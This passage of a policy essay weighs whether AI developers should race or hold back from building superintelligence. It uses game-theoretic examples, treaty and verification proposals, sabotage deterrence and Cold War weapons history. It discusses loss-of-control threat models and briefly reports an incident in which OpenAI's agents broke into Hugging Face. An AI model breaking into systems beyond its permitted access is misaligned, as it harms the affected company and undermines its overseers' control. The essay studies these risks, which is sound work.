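Her own examples are more ordinary. Researchers can decline to work on the most dangerous systems, and funders can move money from making AI more powerful to understanding it. Companies can agree in advance which discoveries would make them pause. They can also publish less of what helps competitors, or lobby for limits on computing power. Different countries could develop similar rules separately, because all of them have reason to fear losing power to a machine.

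People have given up or delayed valuable technologies before. American regulators barred human trials of vaccines against strep A from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the infection kills about 500,000 people a year. Few countries have pursued cloning or genetically modifying humans, although they have no explicit agreement not to and Grace thinks they might gain a competitive advantage. These cases show that commercial value doesn't make a technology inevitable. They are weaker evidence about superintelligence, because no government feared that a rival with better vaccines would soon dominate it.

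Grace also questions whether a builder facing a determined rival should go faster. In one of her models, two players divide their effort between safety and speed, and part of each player's safety work also helps the other. In her example, unaligned AGI has a 7% chance of causing doom and a further 7% chance of locking in a mediocre future. The rival puts all its effort into speed, and half the builder's safety work carries over to the rival. The builder does best to put all its effort into safety, because this gets the rival halfway to full safety, though it leaves the builder no chance of finishing first.

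She doesn't claim the model is very good. The answer also depends on how much of the research the rival would use. But a builder can do this research while seeking an agreement, and it improves the fallback. If shared research cut the more dangerous rival's *q* from 60% to 40%, *f* would rise from 0.2 to 0.3, and the chance of an agreement would need to exceed 33% instead of 43%.

### Conditional promises and stopping first

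Demis Hassabis and Dario Amodei said at Davos in January 2026 that they would favour a pause if their competitors joined it. Either could make this a conditional promise to stop at a stated level of capability once every competitor he named had promised the same. The promise would bind nobody if any of them refused, so he would give up little by offering it. The offer would also put some pressure on a competitor that claimed to be racing only because it had to.

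One of Grace's games shows why a promise may not be enough. A player who builds loses 1 unit and has an even chance of destroying everything, in which case both players lose 10. If only one player builds and the world survives, that player takes 10 from the other. Building alone is worth −1 on average, so neither player wants to build if the other won't. If the other builds, building too is worth −6 on average and staying out is worth −10. By our calculation, a player should hold back only if it is more than 80% sure that the other will. A company's promise may not give its rival that much confidence, especially when breaking it would be hard to detect.

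Competitors who agree to slow down may also face antitrust problems, as Geoff Penington of OpenAI noted while supporting a coordinated slowdown. An agreement among today's leading companies wouldn't bind companies founded later.

Employees have a version of the same problem. In the comments on *Safety researchers should take a public stance*, someone working on AI capabilities at Anthropic called the world's approach to AI "incredibly reckless". They said they would probably quit if many people at other companies felt similarly, but doubted that any sizeable group elsewhere reasoned this way. Staff at several companies could all be in this position without knowing it, so even someone who isn't ready to leave has a good reason to speak publicly.

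A company could also stop without waiting for anyone. The forum post *A frontier AI company should shut down* proposes that one of the leading companies close and announce that it can't make its product safe. The post argues that governments would find it hard to ignore a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars closing for that reason, and that other companies might begin to think coordination was possible. It concedes that a closure probably wouldn't produce good regulation by itself.

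Because a closure would also end the company's safety research, the post suggests that the company instead stop building and spend its whole budget on safety research and international coordination until the money runs out. One commenter thought that only OpenAI or Anthropic would be believed if it closed, because people would assume that a less successful company was losing money and had found a noble excuse.

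Yudkowsky and Soares expect even less from a company's closure. In *Workable Plans Will Involve Telling AI Companies “No”*, a page on the website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they predict that if Sam Altman tried to shut down OpenAI, the company and Microsoft would resist and might replace him. They also predict that if he succeeded, another developer would continue the work.

Closing one company could still reduce the risk. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, going from five evenly matched teams to four lowered the average chance of disaster by about six percentage points, without counting any effect on governments. The real benefit could be smaller, because the company's staff and chips might go to its competitors.

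### Spending a lead on safety

A builder that is ahead could keep building but slow down before the most dangerous steps, using its lead to make the system safer. This needs no agreement, but it works only while the lead lasts. MIRI's *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* estimates that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months.

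How much a six-month pause would help depends on how quickly safety improves. Binder assumed that risk falls by 10% of its current level each year. At that rate, the pause lowers a risk of 50% to about 47%. Against the more dangerous rival, we calculate that the pause is worthwhile only if the chance of being overtaken is below about 8%. If safety work could halve the risk in a year, the pause would lower it from 50% to 35%, and the builder could accept a 33% chance of being overtaken.

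AI systems that help with research may make the faster rate more realistic. One supporter of slowing down said he used to think it was pointless, but had been shocked by how much AI agents had sped up the best safety researchers he knew. He now thought an extra six months might decide the outcome. Agents also speed up capabilities work, so a pause helps most if the company moves its agents from capabilities to safety.

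The six-month lead is also a national one, and no single company can use all of it because its American competitors are much closer. A government could let all the companies use the lead by making them slow down together.

The leading country can also try to protect or enlarge its lead. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) notes that international cooperation may be unnecessary if the United States stays ahead through strong export controls on AI chips and very strong security around its models. This would give the government more time for safety work, though a careless government might not use it that way. It also does nothing about a danger that no developer knows how to remove.

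### A treaty that both sides can check

People have been drafting AI treaties since the early days of the current race. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) proposed a worldwide moratorium on dangerous AI development and borrowed principles from the treaties on nuclear proliferation and chemical weapons. MIRI's more detailed 2025 draft would stop progress towards superintelligence until people learn how to build it safely, which might take decades, while leaving existing AI applications in use.

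The draft limits training by the number of arithmetic operations it takes, measured in FLOP (floating-point operations).

| Operations used in training | Rule |
|---|---|
| Fewer than 10²² | No approval needed |
| Between 10²² and 10²⁴ | Approval and monitoring |
| More than 10²⁴ | Prohibited |

Training the most advanced AI models takes thousands of specialised chips, which are expensive and come from a few suppliers. The parties would find existing chips through customs and company records, power consumption, intelligence work, inspections and whistleblowers, and would track new ones from the factory. Anyone with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, worth about 500,000 dollars in 2025, would have to keep the hardware in a monitored facility, where inspectors could check whether it was running existing models or training new ones.

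If each H100 performs about 5 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, a cheat who stayed just below that limit with 16 of them would need about two weeks to reach the lower threshold and about four years to reach the upper one. A secret project would therefore have to combine many small sites, which gives inspectors and informers more chances to find it.

Better algorithms can produce more capable systems with the same number of operations, so systems would still improve every year under a fixed limit. The draft therefore also restricts research that advances towards superintelligence or makes cheating easier to hide. This restriction is much harder to enforce than the limit, since a researcher can improve an algorithm with little equipment, and the proposed checks rely heavily on interviews and whistleblowers. It would also need to cover some legitimate machine learning work, and MIRI's researchers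 admit that it might have to expand.

The United States and China would lead an executive council and persuade or pressure other countries to join. A deal between the two alone might gain only a couple of years before someone else caught up, so the draft provides for sanctions, export controls and, if necessary, action to disrupt a forbidden project. MIRI's researchers acknowledge that countries would forgo useful AI, inspections could expose secrets, industry and financial markets would suffer, and the United States would give up its technological lead. They think the arrangement could also help authoritarian governments, but less than continuing the race would. They believe the draft would be technically sufficient if countries adopted it today, but say the political will doesn't exist.

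Verification doesn't have to be perfect. Once an agreement exists, the builder in the 50% example does better by trusting its rival than by building, as long as the chance that the rival cheats successfully is below 57%, the break-even chance from the original calculation. But a party may also cheat because it wants to win, and inspections have to be good enough to discourage that too.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) describes more than 20 ways to check compliance, arranged in six layers. The methods within each layer are similar and together cover the whole task, so a state that defeated one layer would still face the others. A state with an even chance of evading each of three independent layers would evade all three only one time in eight. One method uses sensors on chips to estimate how much computation they perform. Testing public products would not be enough, because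 it would miss secret systems and couldn't show how a developer had trained a model. Several methods still need research and development.

Katzke and Futerman are optimistic because inspections have historically worked best when a forbidden technology was easy to distinguish from civilian ones and played little part in the economy. They think a superintelligence project would meet both conditions. But even if the project is separate from the economy, its equipment isn't, because the chips used to train a superintelligence can also run ordinary commercial AI. This is why MIRI's draft would monitor nearly every large collection of these chips.

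David Krueger, who helped set up Britain's AI Safety Institute, wants enforceable international limits on AI capabilities. Mattila's *Preventing Apocalypse or a Political Power Grab* reports that Krueger has suggested the most robust way to stop the race would be to stop making advanced AI chips. Inspectors could then watch a few factories instead of every data centre. But the chips already in use would still need monitoring, and nobody could get new ones, even for harmless purposes.

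### Threatening sabotage

States might restrain one another without a formal agreement. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, describes a standoff called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, in which rivals would sabotage any state's bid for dominance through AI. They could begin with spying and covert interference in training, then move to open cyberattacks and, at the extreme, strikes on data centres. Knowing this, each state would have less reason to make such a bid.

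A threat of this kind requires less trust than a treaty but nearly as much information. Each state has to know how far its rival has got, and both need the same understanding of which projects would provoke an attack. If the last steps to superintelligence happen quickly inside a company's own computers, the other state might find out too late. A rival could also bury its data centres or spread the work among many of them.

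The larger objection is that sabotage could start a war. Katzke and Futerman warn that a state might wrongly believe it could contain a limited strike. Suppose the threat of sabotage lowers the more dangerous rival's chance of building from 90% to 50%. As in the earlier example, that is enough to make holding back better than building. If we count a major war as no better than extinction, a 9% chance of one would cancel that advantage.

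Deterrence also restrains the state that practises it. The United States couldn't expect China to accept the threat of sabotage while American companies built the same technology, so a builder can't cite deterrence as a reason to continue. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, who oppose racing to AGI, think that international cooperation, perhaps supplemented by carefully designed deterrence, would bring most of the benefits expected from racing at much less risk.

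Under MIRI's treaty, members would also resort to sabotage if sanctions failed, but they would have agreed beforehand on what was forbidden and would have inspections to settle doubts. This should make an attack by mistake less likely.

### One project instead of several

Rivals who both want superintelligence could build it together. A 2023 proposal for a Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC) would give one international institution the exclusive right to develop the most advanced AI and impose a moratorium everywhere else. The consortium's members would have no competitor to beat, so they could take more time over safety. They would also share the result, which would remove much of the fear of losing.

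If each member values a shared success at 0.9 and *p* is 50%, the joint project is better than building alone when its own risk is below 44%. It can easily meet that condition if racing causes most of the danger. But sharing the work may hardly help if the danger comes from nobody knowing how to control a superintelligence. MIRI's researchers make this objection to plans that put regulators or an international body in charge, since those people don't know how to align superintelligence either.

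A joint project is also no easier to enforce than a ban, because its members would still have to stop outsiders from building the technology and stop each other from building it in secret. With *n* at 0.9, as here, they would do better to agree that nobody should build it. A joint project makes most sense for people who want the technology soon, or who doubt that a ban could last but think a monopoly might.

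### Signs of political will in 2026

The Google DeepMind researcher who thought a ban had no chance also expected at most about 50 employees of AI companies to call for everyone to stop. In July 2026, 1,224 employees signed a letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the American government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". The blogger thezvi reports in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that the signatories included Amodei, several other founders of Anthropic, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. Both companies endorsed the letter.

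This doesn't show that the researcher was wrong, because the letter is much milder than a demand to shut everyone down. The signatories want governments to be able to slow AI development later, and don't ask anyone to slow it now. People could therefore sign even if they disagreed about the size of the danger or when a slowdown should begin. The signatories were also a minority of their colleagues. One count, using staff numbers from LinkedIn, put them at 9.8% of Anthropic's employees, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of those at Google and DeepMind. Almost no one notable from Musk's company signed.

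Soares thought the letter understated the problem. If experts disagreed about whether a bridge had a 2% or a 90% chance of collapse, he wrote, the authorities would close it at once, and the engineers would look bad if they began a joint statement by praising its potential for commuters. thezvi answered that the letter needed vaguer wording to get so many influential signatures. Both may be right, since the letter is good evidence that people inside the companies want a way to slow down, but not that they would accept a halt.

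The letter made one part of the rival argument harder to defend. The signatories wrote that the world lacks the tools to control the pace of AI, and so admitted that premise 4 is partly a result of choices. Dean Ball of OpenAI thought a commitment by the United States and China would be enough to begin with. If governments can build the tools, a company that treats the absence of an agreement as fixed is overlooking its own ability to help change that.

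OpenAI was evidently able to stop some work without waiting for its competitors. It paused parts of its frontier development after its agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*. But the pause followed a serious incident, and OpenAI released a major new model soon afterwards, so the pause is weak evidence of how it would respond to a danger that hadn't yet caused visible harm.

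A few days after that release, Pachocki wrote that no company had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep "scaling at maximum speed for much longer". Two days later the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, gave the government's version of the rival argument: "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." He added that nothing else would matter if China pulled ahead.

Taken literally, Bessent's reason supports finding out whether China would pause if the United States did too. Grace argued in 2022 that if only fear of China keeps the United States from accepting limits, China is in an excellent position to reduce the danger by proposing that both countries slow down. A refusal by either government would be useful evidence about premise 2, but the other government would have to ask to get it.

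### Building while asking for restraint

Most of these developers want to keep building while they seek an agreement, and an example shows why. Suppose a leading builder has a 10% chance of securing an agreement while it keeps building. With *p* at 50% and *n* at 0.9, doing both is worth 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.5, or 0.54. If it stopped and the talks failed, the more dangerous rival would build, an outcome worth only 0.2. Stopping would therefore be the better choice only if it raised the chance of an agreement from 10% to at least about 49%.

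The requirement is lower if the standard is survival. Building and asking brings a 45% chance of extinction, and stopping would reduce that risk if the chance of an agreement rose above 25%.

Building quickly also leaves less time to negotiate. If an agreement has a 10% chance of arriving in any given year, the chance that it arrives before a builder finishes is 19% if the builder takes two years and 41% if it slows down and takes five. MIRI's researchers add that an agreement may become harder to enforce as AI improves, because better algorithms and more widely available hardware would make secret projects easier to hide. A builder that says it wants a treaty can therefore make one harder to enforce through its own discoveries.

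Governments have reason to ask what a company gives up when it calls for restraint. Alex Bores, a member of the New York State Assembly, accused technology companies of paying lobbyists to oppose what they publicly support. He pointed to OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat bills in Massachusetts and other states that would require outside audits. OpenAI says it is preparing safeguards that governments don't yet require, including a formal policy for publicly reporting serious incidents. Such a policy would be useful, but because it is voluntary, the company could abandon it if it became expensive.

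Yudkowsky and Soares think a workable plan can't depend on the companies' agreement. They advise governments to consult experts on chips, data centres and foreign compliance, and to give the heads of AI companies no veto. A builder that sincerely wants restraint should accept this. It could support a binding limit on itself and open its data centres to inspectors who are testing verification methods. It would give up some speed and secrecy by doing so, which is partly why others would believe it was sincere.

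A company could also let its staff speak openly. The Google DeepMind researcher expected that employees who kept telling journalists the race should stop would lose permission to give interviews, and thought this normal for a large company. The commenter who had asked for the "shut everyone down" statement replied that a company that silenced them would be using their safety research to make the race look responsible. Companies can evidently tolerate some candour, since Anthropic's Evan Hubinger said publicly that his company was trying its best but had no plan to solve alignment for superintelligence and was "not clearly on track" to have one.

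## Past weapons decisions made with a rival in view

Governments have opened archives and participants have written memoirs about older weapons, so we can often check what a rival would have done if a weapon's developer had held back. Nobody can yet check this for an AI developer's rival. In each of the four cases below, people had to decide about a dangerous weapon while worrying that an enemy might build it too.

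### The German bomb

Chemists in Berlin discovered nuclear fission in December 1938, and physicists who had fled the Nazis feared that their former colleagues would make a weapon from it. Albert Einstein signed a letter warning President Franklin Roosevelt in August 1939, and in 1941 Roosevelt made an atomic bomb a top priority. The people behind the project thought *b* was high and *v* very low. They saw few other options because they could not trust a promise from Hitler or inspect his laboratories. *In Any Light* (Galison and Bernstein, 1989) found that virtually no scientist challenged the work before Germany's defeat.

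Holloway writes in *Nuclear Weapons and the Escalation of the Cold War, 1945-1962* that Germany decided in 1942 not to make a serious effort to build a bomb. In The New York Review of Books in 1982, McGeorge Bundy called the American belief that Germany was racing to build one a "false fear".

In November 1944, an Allied intelligence mission called Alsos followed the army into Strasbourg and found the papers of a leading German physicist, Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker. The mission's chief scientist, the physicist Samuel Goudsmit, concluded from them that Germany had no atomic bomb and was nowhere near one. General Leslie Groves, who ran the American bomb project, wanted more proof, so the mission continued until April 1945, when it found a small German reactor that had never sustained a chain reaction.

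Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist, came to the Los Alamos laboratory with the British team because he thought only the threat of retaliation would stop Hitler from using a bomb. When he heard in late 1944 that Germany had abandoned its project, he asked to leave and sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve. Like George in Williams's example, he could expect the work to go on without him.

In a 1985 essay, Rotblat recalled why his colleagues stayed. The most common reason was curiosity about whether their calculations were correct. Others thought the bomb would save American lives by ending the war with Japan, and some feared for their careers. He also recalled Groves saying at a dinner in March 1944 that the bomb's real purpose was to subdue the Soviet Union.

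By then the project had "taken on a larger momentum", as Galison and Bernstein put it. Four days after Rotblat sailed, a government committee recommended developing hydrogen bombs after the war. The American bomb also spurred the Soviet project, which, according to Holloway, was small until Stalin turned it into a crash programme in August 1945, two weeks after Hiroshima.

Starting the Manhattan Project was reasonable on the evidence available in 1941. But the case for it depended on the risk that Germany would build a bomb first, and when that risk ended, hardly anyone except Joseph Rotblat treated that as a reason to stop.

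### Igniting the atmosphere

During the war, some of the same physicists considered a danger that would have killed both the bomb's builders and their rivals. In 1942 Edward Teller suggested that an atomic explosion might heat the air enough for nitrogen nuclei to fuse. If the fusion released energy faster than the hot air lost it, the reaction would spread around the world. According to Galison and Bernstein, Teller's first rough equations for a hydrogen bomb raised a similar worry about light elements in the Earth's crust. Better calculations that summer suggested that neither disaster would happen.

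Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller set out the argument that a nuclear bomb would not ignite the atmosphere in a Los Alamos report of 1946, a year after the first bombs exploded. They found that the air would always lose energy to radiation faster than fusion could replace it, even if nitrogen reacted much more readily than they expected. In the least favourable case, the losses were about 1.6 times the gains, and only a bomb far bigger than any then planned could have reached the necessary temperature. They nevertheless recommended further work, because the argument was complicated and lacked good experimental support.

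Arthur Compton, who supervised much of the early research, wrote in his 1956 memoir that it would have been better to accept Nazi slavery than to risk "drawing the final curtain on mankind". The novelist Pearl Buck interviewed him for a 1959 magazine article. She reported that he would have stopped the project if the chance of destroying the Earth had been more than about three in a million, and that the calculated chance was slightly lower.

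There are good reasons to doubt that anyone used this limit. The figure comes from a second-hand account 17 years after the event, and the 1946 report contains no such probability. Hans Bethe, who led the theoretical physicists at Los Alamos, later insisted that ignition was impossible, so there had been no odds to weigh.

Even so, the reported limit of three in a million is a useful comparison. A 50% chance of extinction is about 170,000 times as large. Someone who would stop the project at that limit must value the alternative at 0.999997 or more on the scale used here, even with Hitler as the rival. Compton also didn't argue that Germany might ignite the atmosphere anyway, although a German bomb would have carried the same risk.

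Such a strict limit is hard to apply because the calculation may be wrong. If there is one chance in a thousand that it contains a serious mistake and, if it does, one chance in a hundred that ignition is possible, the risk is ten in a million, already more than three times the limit. Experts in this field did make mistakes. In 1954 American designers expected the Bravo hydrogen bomb test to yield about six megatons (millions of tons of TNT), but it yielded 15 because they had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium would hardly react.

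The physicists could at least calculate the danger from physics they largely understood, which nobody can do for superintelligence.

### The advice against the hydrogen bomb

A hydrogen bomb, or "Super", uses an atomic bomb to set off nuclear fusion. In 1949 nobody knew how to make one, and American work on it had been slow. On 29 August the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb, several years earlier than the CIA had thought likely. An American plane detected the debris. On 5 October Lewis Strauss, a member of the Atomic Energy Commission, which ran the American nuclear programme, proposed an effort to build the Super on the scale of the wartime atomic bomb project.

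The Commission consulted its scientific advisers, the General Advisory Committee (1949), chaired by J. Robert Oppenheimer. The committee reported on 30 October. All eight members present opposed an all-out effort to build the weapon, although they thought such an effort had a better than even chance of succeeding within five years. They expected the weapon to be hundreds of times as powerful as existing bombs, with its power limited only by the weight that a plane or ship could carry. They feared the slaughter of civilians and worldwide radioactive contamination, harms that mostly fall short of extinction.

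The committee wasn't proposing general disarmament. It recommended making atomic bombs suitable for the battlefield and studying how to produce more bomb material. It also supported "boosted" atomic bombs, which use a little fusion to make fission more efficient.

Six members wanted an unconditional promise not to build the Super, and they answered the rival argument in an annex to the report. They wrote that the Soviet Union might not succeed within a decade and that American work on the weapon would not deter it from trying. They added that if the Soviet Union did succeed and used the weapon, the United States could retaliate with atomic bombs to comparable effect. This last point contradicts premise 3, because it implies that the United States would be little worse off if only its rival had the Super.

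The other two members, Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi, called the weapon "necessarily an evil thing considered in any light". They proposed that the United States invite other nations to join a "solemn pledge" not to build it. They thought the pledge could work without inspectors because a test could probably be detected from abroad, and the committee had found that nobody could be confident of a design without testing it. If another country broke the pledge, the United States would still have its atomic bombs. Fermi later testified that he had wanted to "outlaw the thing before it was born" (Polenberg, 2002, *In the Matter of J. Robert Oppenheimer*).

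Galison and Bernstein point out two gaps in this advice. The majority thought the United States would be safe without the Super even if the Soviet Union had one, while Fermi and Rabi's condition implied that the United States might then need one too. Neither group explained why the other was wrong. The members also didn't explain why they now opposed a weapon whose slower development most of them had supported since 1947.

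### "Can the Russians do it?"

Strauss put the case for matching a rival to a fellow commissioner, the physicist Henry Smyth, in three written questions. Smyth answered yes to the first two, which asked whether the Soviet Union could build a hydrogen bomb and whether it was reasonable to assume that it might try. The third asked whether the United States could afford not to have one. "I don't know," Smyth wrote, and asked whether the country could afford the international situation for which it was partly responsible. Strauss called this an oversimplification.

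Nobody in Washington had good evidence about Soviet plans. The physicists Ernest Lawrence and Luis Alvarez told Senator Brien McMahon that the Soviets might already be ahead. They reasoned that the Soviets had a leading expert on light elements, Pyotr Kapitza, and a strong incentive to concentrate on a weapon where they weren't already behind. John Manley, the associate director of Los Alamos, admitted that Americans knew almost nothing about the Soviet effort.

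The advisers and their opponents also disagreed about how the Soviet Union would respond to American restraint. Alvarez recalled Oppenheimer telling him that the Soviet Union would build the bomb if the United States did and would not if it didn't, which describes a stag hunt. The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, assumed that American restraint would not prevent development elsewhere, and called it "intolerable" for the Soviet Union alone to have the weapon. The Secretary of State, Dean Acheson, could not see how to persuade a "paranoid adversary" to disarm by example. Bundy writes that neither Oppenheimer nor James Conant, the committee's most determined opponent of the Super, ever gave solid reasons for hoping that the Soviet Union would follow American restraint.

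The commissioners split three to two against the Super, and President Harry Truman appointed Acheson and two others to advise him. These advisers recommended going ahead. Their meeting with Truman on 31 January 1950 lasted seven minutes. According to an account that probably came from Acheson, Truman asked, "Can the Russians do it?" When everyone nodded, he said that in that case "we have no choice". He announced his decision the same day, and in March he secretly ordered an all-out effort.

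He asked what the Soviet Union could do, not what it would do if the United States held back. He also did not ask whether the two countries could agree to stop, or how much harm a Soviet lead would do. A poll taken around the time of the announcement found 73% in favour of building the weapon, but about half wanted the government to seek an agreement with Moscow first.

### What the Soviet Union was doing

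American restraint alone would probably not have stopped the Soviet programme. Soviet documents published since the Cold War show that a group under the physicist Igor Tamm began studying the hydrogen bomb in 1948, and that the government ordered one built in February 1950, less than four weeks after Truman's announcement. The Nuclear Museum's *Soviet Hydrogen Bomb Program* (2014) attributes the programme's high priority to the successful test of August 1949 and to a wish to counter the "American threat". According to *Thermonuclear milestones* (1996), espionage helped the early Soviet theorists, but they developed many important ideas independently.

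Andrei Sakharov, who worked in Tamm's group, wrote in his memoirs that Soviet leaders would have seen American restraint as a trick or a sign of weakness, and would have gone ahead either way. His account is strong evidence against Oppenheimer's hope, but weaker evidence against a mutual pledge, which would have given Stalin something in return and let the United States detect a breach. It still suggests that Stalin might have refused such a pledge, or agreed to it and continued the work in secret.

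The next table shows the order of the main tests.

| Date | Country | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Spring 1951 | United States | First thermonuclear experiments |
| 1 November 1952 | United States | A 10-megaton device, not yet a practical weapon |
| 12 August 1953 | Soviet Union | A 400-kiloton bomb, partly powered by fusion |
| 1 March 1954 | United States | A 15-megaton bomb that could be adapted for aircraft |
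| November 1955 | Soviet Union | Its first true superbomb, yielding a few megatons |

The Soviet hydrogen bomb came nine months after the American one if the 1953 bomb counts, or three years after if only a true superbomb does. The 1953 bomb was much less powerful than the American device of 1952, but *The Soviet Response* notes that, unlike that device, it was small enough to drop from a plane.

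### Whether the United States missed a chance

Strauss thought Truman had acted just in time. He argued that if the United States had waited for a Soviet test, it might never have had time to catch up.

Herbert York, a physicist who had directed an American weapons laboratory, tested this claim against the actual dates. In *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb* he imagined that the United States gave up the Super in 1950 while the Soviet Union carried on. The Soviet test of August 1953 would have alerted Washington, and by then American scientists could have used better computers and the results of their work on boosted bombs. York estimated that an American superbomb would have followed between September 1955 and April 1956. In the worst plausible case, the Soviet Union would still have tested its superbomb in November 1955, giving it a lead of five months at most. The United States would have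 had its large stock of atomic bombs throughout, including a 500-kiloton design.

York thought a Soviet delay until 1957 or 1958 more likely, because the American test of 1952 had shown Soviet scientists that a better design existed, and its fallout may have given them clues. This part of his argument is less certain, since later Russian accounts give Soviet scientists more credit for working independently. In the best case, the delay would have lasted until Dwight Eisenhower and Nikita Khrushchev, who were more interested in arms control, could negotiate. York thought the chance of this was much less than even, but worth a small risk.

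Bundy found York's technical case persuasive but thought no president could have survived politically if the United States had renounced the hydrogen bomb and the Soviet Union had gone ahead with it. He concluded that Truman was right on the choice presented to him, but complained that nobody had presented another. The United States could have proposed that neither country test a thermonuclear device large enough for the other to detect, while both continued theoretical work. Fermi and Rabi had come close to suggesting this, but there is no record that anyone asked them to elaborate.

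Bundy blamed the failure to propose a test ban on secrecy, mistrust of Moscow and personal hostility among the advisers. The proposal also had to come before the first test, because afterwards one side would know how to make the weapon. Vannevar Bush, who had overseen wartime research, saw this and appealed to Acheson early in 1952, but by then Acheson thought the programme had too much momentum to stop. Bundy's point was that neither government ever asked the other to agree to a ban. He didn't claim that Stalin would have accepted one, or that a world without hydrogen bombs would have been better in every way.

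Galison and Bernstein call Truman's decision "virtually inevitable", given his own inclinations, his worries about public opinion and his respect for Acheson. This is compatible with Bundy's view, because a decision can be predictable and still leave out a good option.

Whether the pledge was worth trying depends largely on how bad failure would have been. Suppose building was worth 0.80 to the United States and a lasting pledge 0.95. If York is right that the country could have caught up quickly, a failed pledge might have been worth 0.78, and the attempt needed at least a 12% chance of success to be worthwhile. If failure would have left the United States at Moscow's mercy, as Strauss feared, and was worth only 0.40, the required chance rises to 73%. York's dates support 0.78 much better than 0.40, so even someone sceptical of Stalin could have favoured proposing a pledge.

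A pledge would still have needed careful drafting, because the boosted bombs that the committee supported also used fusion. The two countries would have had to agree where boosting ended and the Super began. The Soviet bomb of 1953 would probably have violated any such agreement, giving the United States more than two years' warning of a true Soviet superbomb.

The United States and the Soviet Union each built thousands of hydrogen bombs. Neither has used one in war, although by Kennedy's estimate they came close during the Cuban missile crisis in 1962. Holloway finds that by the mid-1950s the leaders of the nuclear states understood that nuclear war was unacceptable and knew that the others did too. Defenders of Truman's decision can point to this shared understanding as a benefit of the weapons, but the benefit depended on deterrence continuing to work.

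### Biological weapons

On 25 November 1969, President Richard Nixon renounced US biological weapons without waiting for the Soviet Union to do the same. He ordered the military to dispose of its stocks and limited research to defence. He warned that such weapons could have uncontrollable consequences, including global epidemics. His advisers also thought the United States had little need for them, because it could answer a biological attack with nuclear weapons. They worried that further American work might show poorer countries how to make a cheap weapon of mass destruction.

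The superpowers then negotiated the Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1972 and came into force in 1975. It bans developing, producing and stockpiling biological weapons but does not provide for inspections. A country that suspects another of cheating can complain to the United Nations Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention and secretly expanded its programme. From the early 1970s it hid much of the work inside Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian organisation that employed tens of thousands of people. Ken Alibek, one of its senior managers, later wrote that he and his colleagues had not believed Nixon's claim to have ended the American programme and assumed that the Americans had hidden it better than the Soviets had hidden theirs. The historian and former diplomat Raymond Garthoff has argued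 that American intelligence encouraged this belief by feeding Moscow false reports of a secret programme, even though the United States had given up its biological weapons.

In 1979 a military plant in Sverdlovsk released anthrax spores, killing at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Western governments suspected the truth but had little proof of the wider Soviet biological weapons programme until Vladimir Pasechnik, a Biopreparat director, defected to Britain in 1989. President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged in 1992 that the programme had violated the Biological Weapons Convention, which had opened for signature 20 years earlier.

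Unilateral restraint failed to influence the Soviet Union, but Nixon's decision to give up the weapons was defensible even with *b* at 100%, because building them would have gained the United States so little. American weapons would not have protected anyone from a Soviet epidemic, and a second programme would have added its own risk of accidents like the one at Sverdlovsk. A state that expected its rival's success to be decisive could not rely on this reasoning.

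The convention's failure shows the risk of trusting promises that nobody can check. It is weaker evidence against Fermi and Rabi's pledge, because a multi-megaton explosion is hard to hide, while a factory that grows anthrax can look much like one that makes vaccines. Current proposals for verifying AI agreements depend on large collections of chips being closer to the explosion than to the factory in how hard they are to hide.

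### Limits of the comparison

Four well-known cases can't show how often the rival argument is right. Restraint would look easier if the list included Sweden, which gave up its plans for nuclear weapons, and South Africa, which dismantled the ones it had built. Any list would also be biased, because nobody would be alive to study a race that had ended in extinction.

The rivals' success also mattered less than many people feared. The United States was the only nuclear power for four years but could not impose its will on the Soviet Union. In 1949 the committee's majority could tolerate a Soviet Super because the United States could still retaliate. If a superintelligence could disable a rival's weapons, the loser might be unable to retaliate, and *v* could be much lower.

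The largest difference is that a nuclear weapon needs human operators, as AI Frontiers points out, while a superintelligence would act by itself. Rendall and colleagues write that earlier arms races also carried the dangers of being overtaken and of starting a war, but that the danger of losing control to the technology is new. Among these weapons, pathogens are the most similar because they can spread after release, but they don't make plans or resist attempts to stop them. Leaders who built hydrogen bombs could still decide not to use them, a choice that a builder who lost control of a superintelligence would no longer have.
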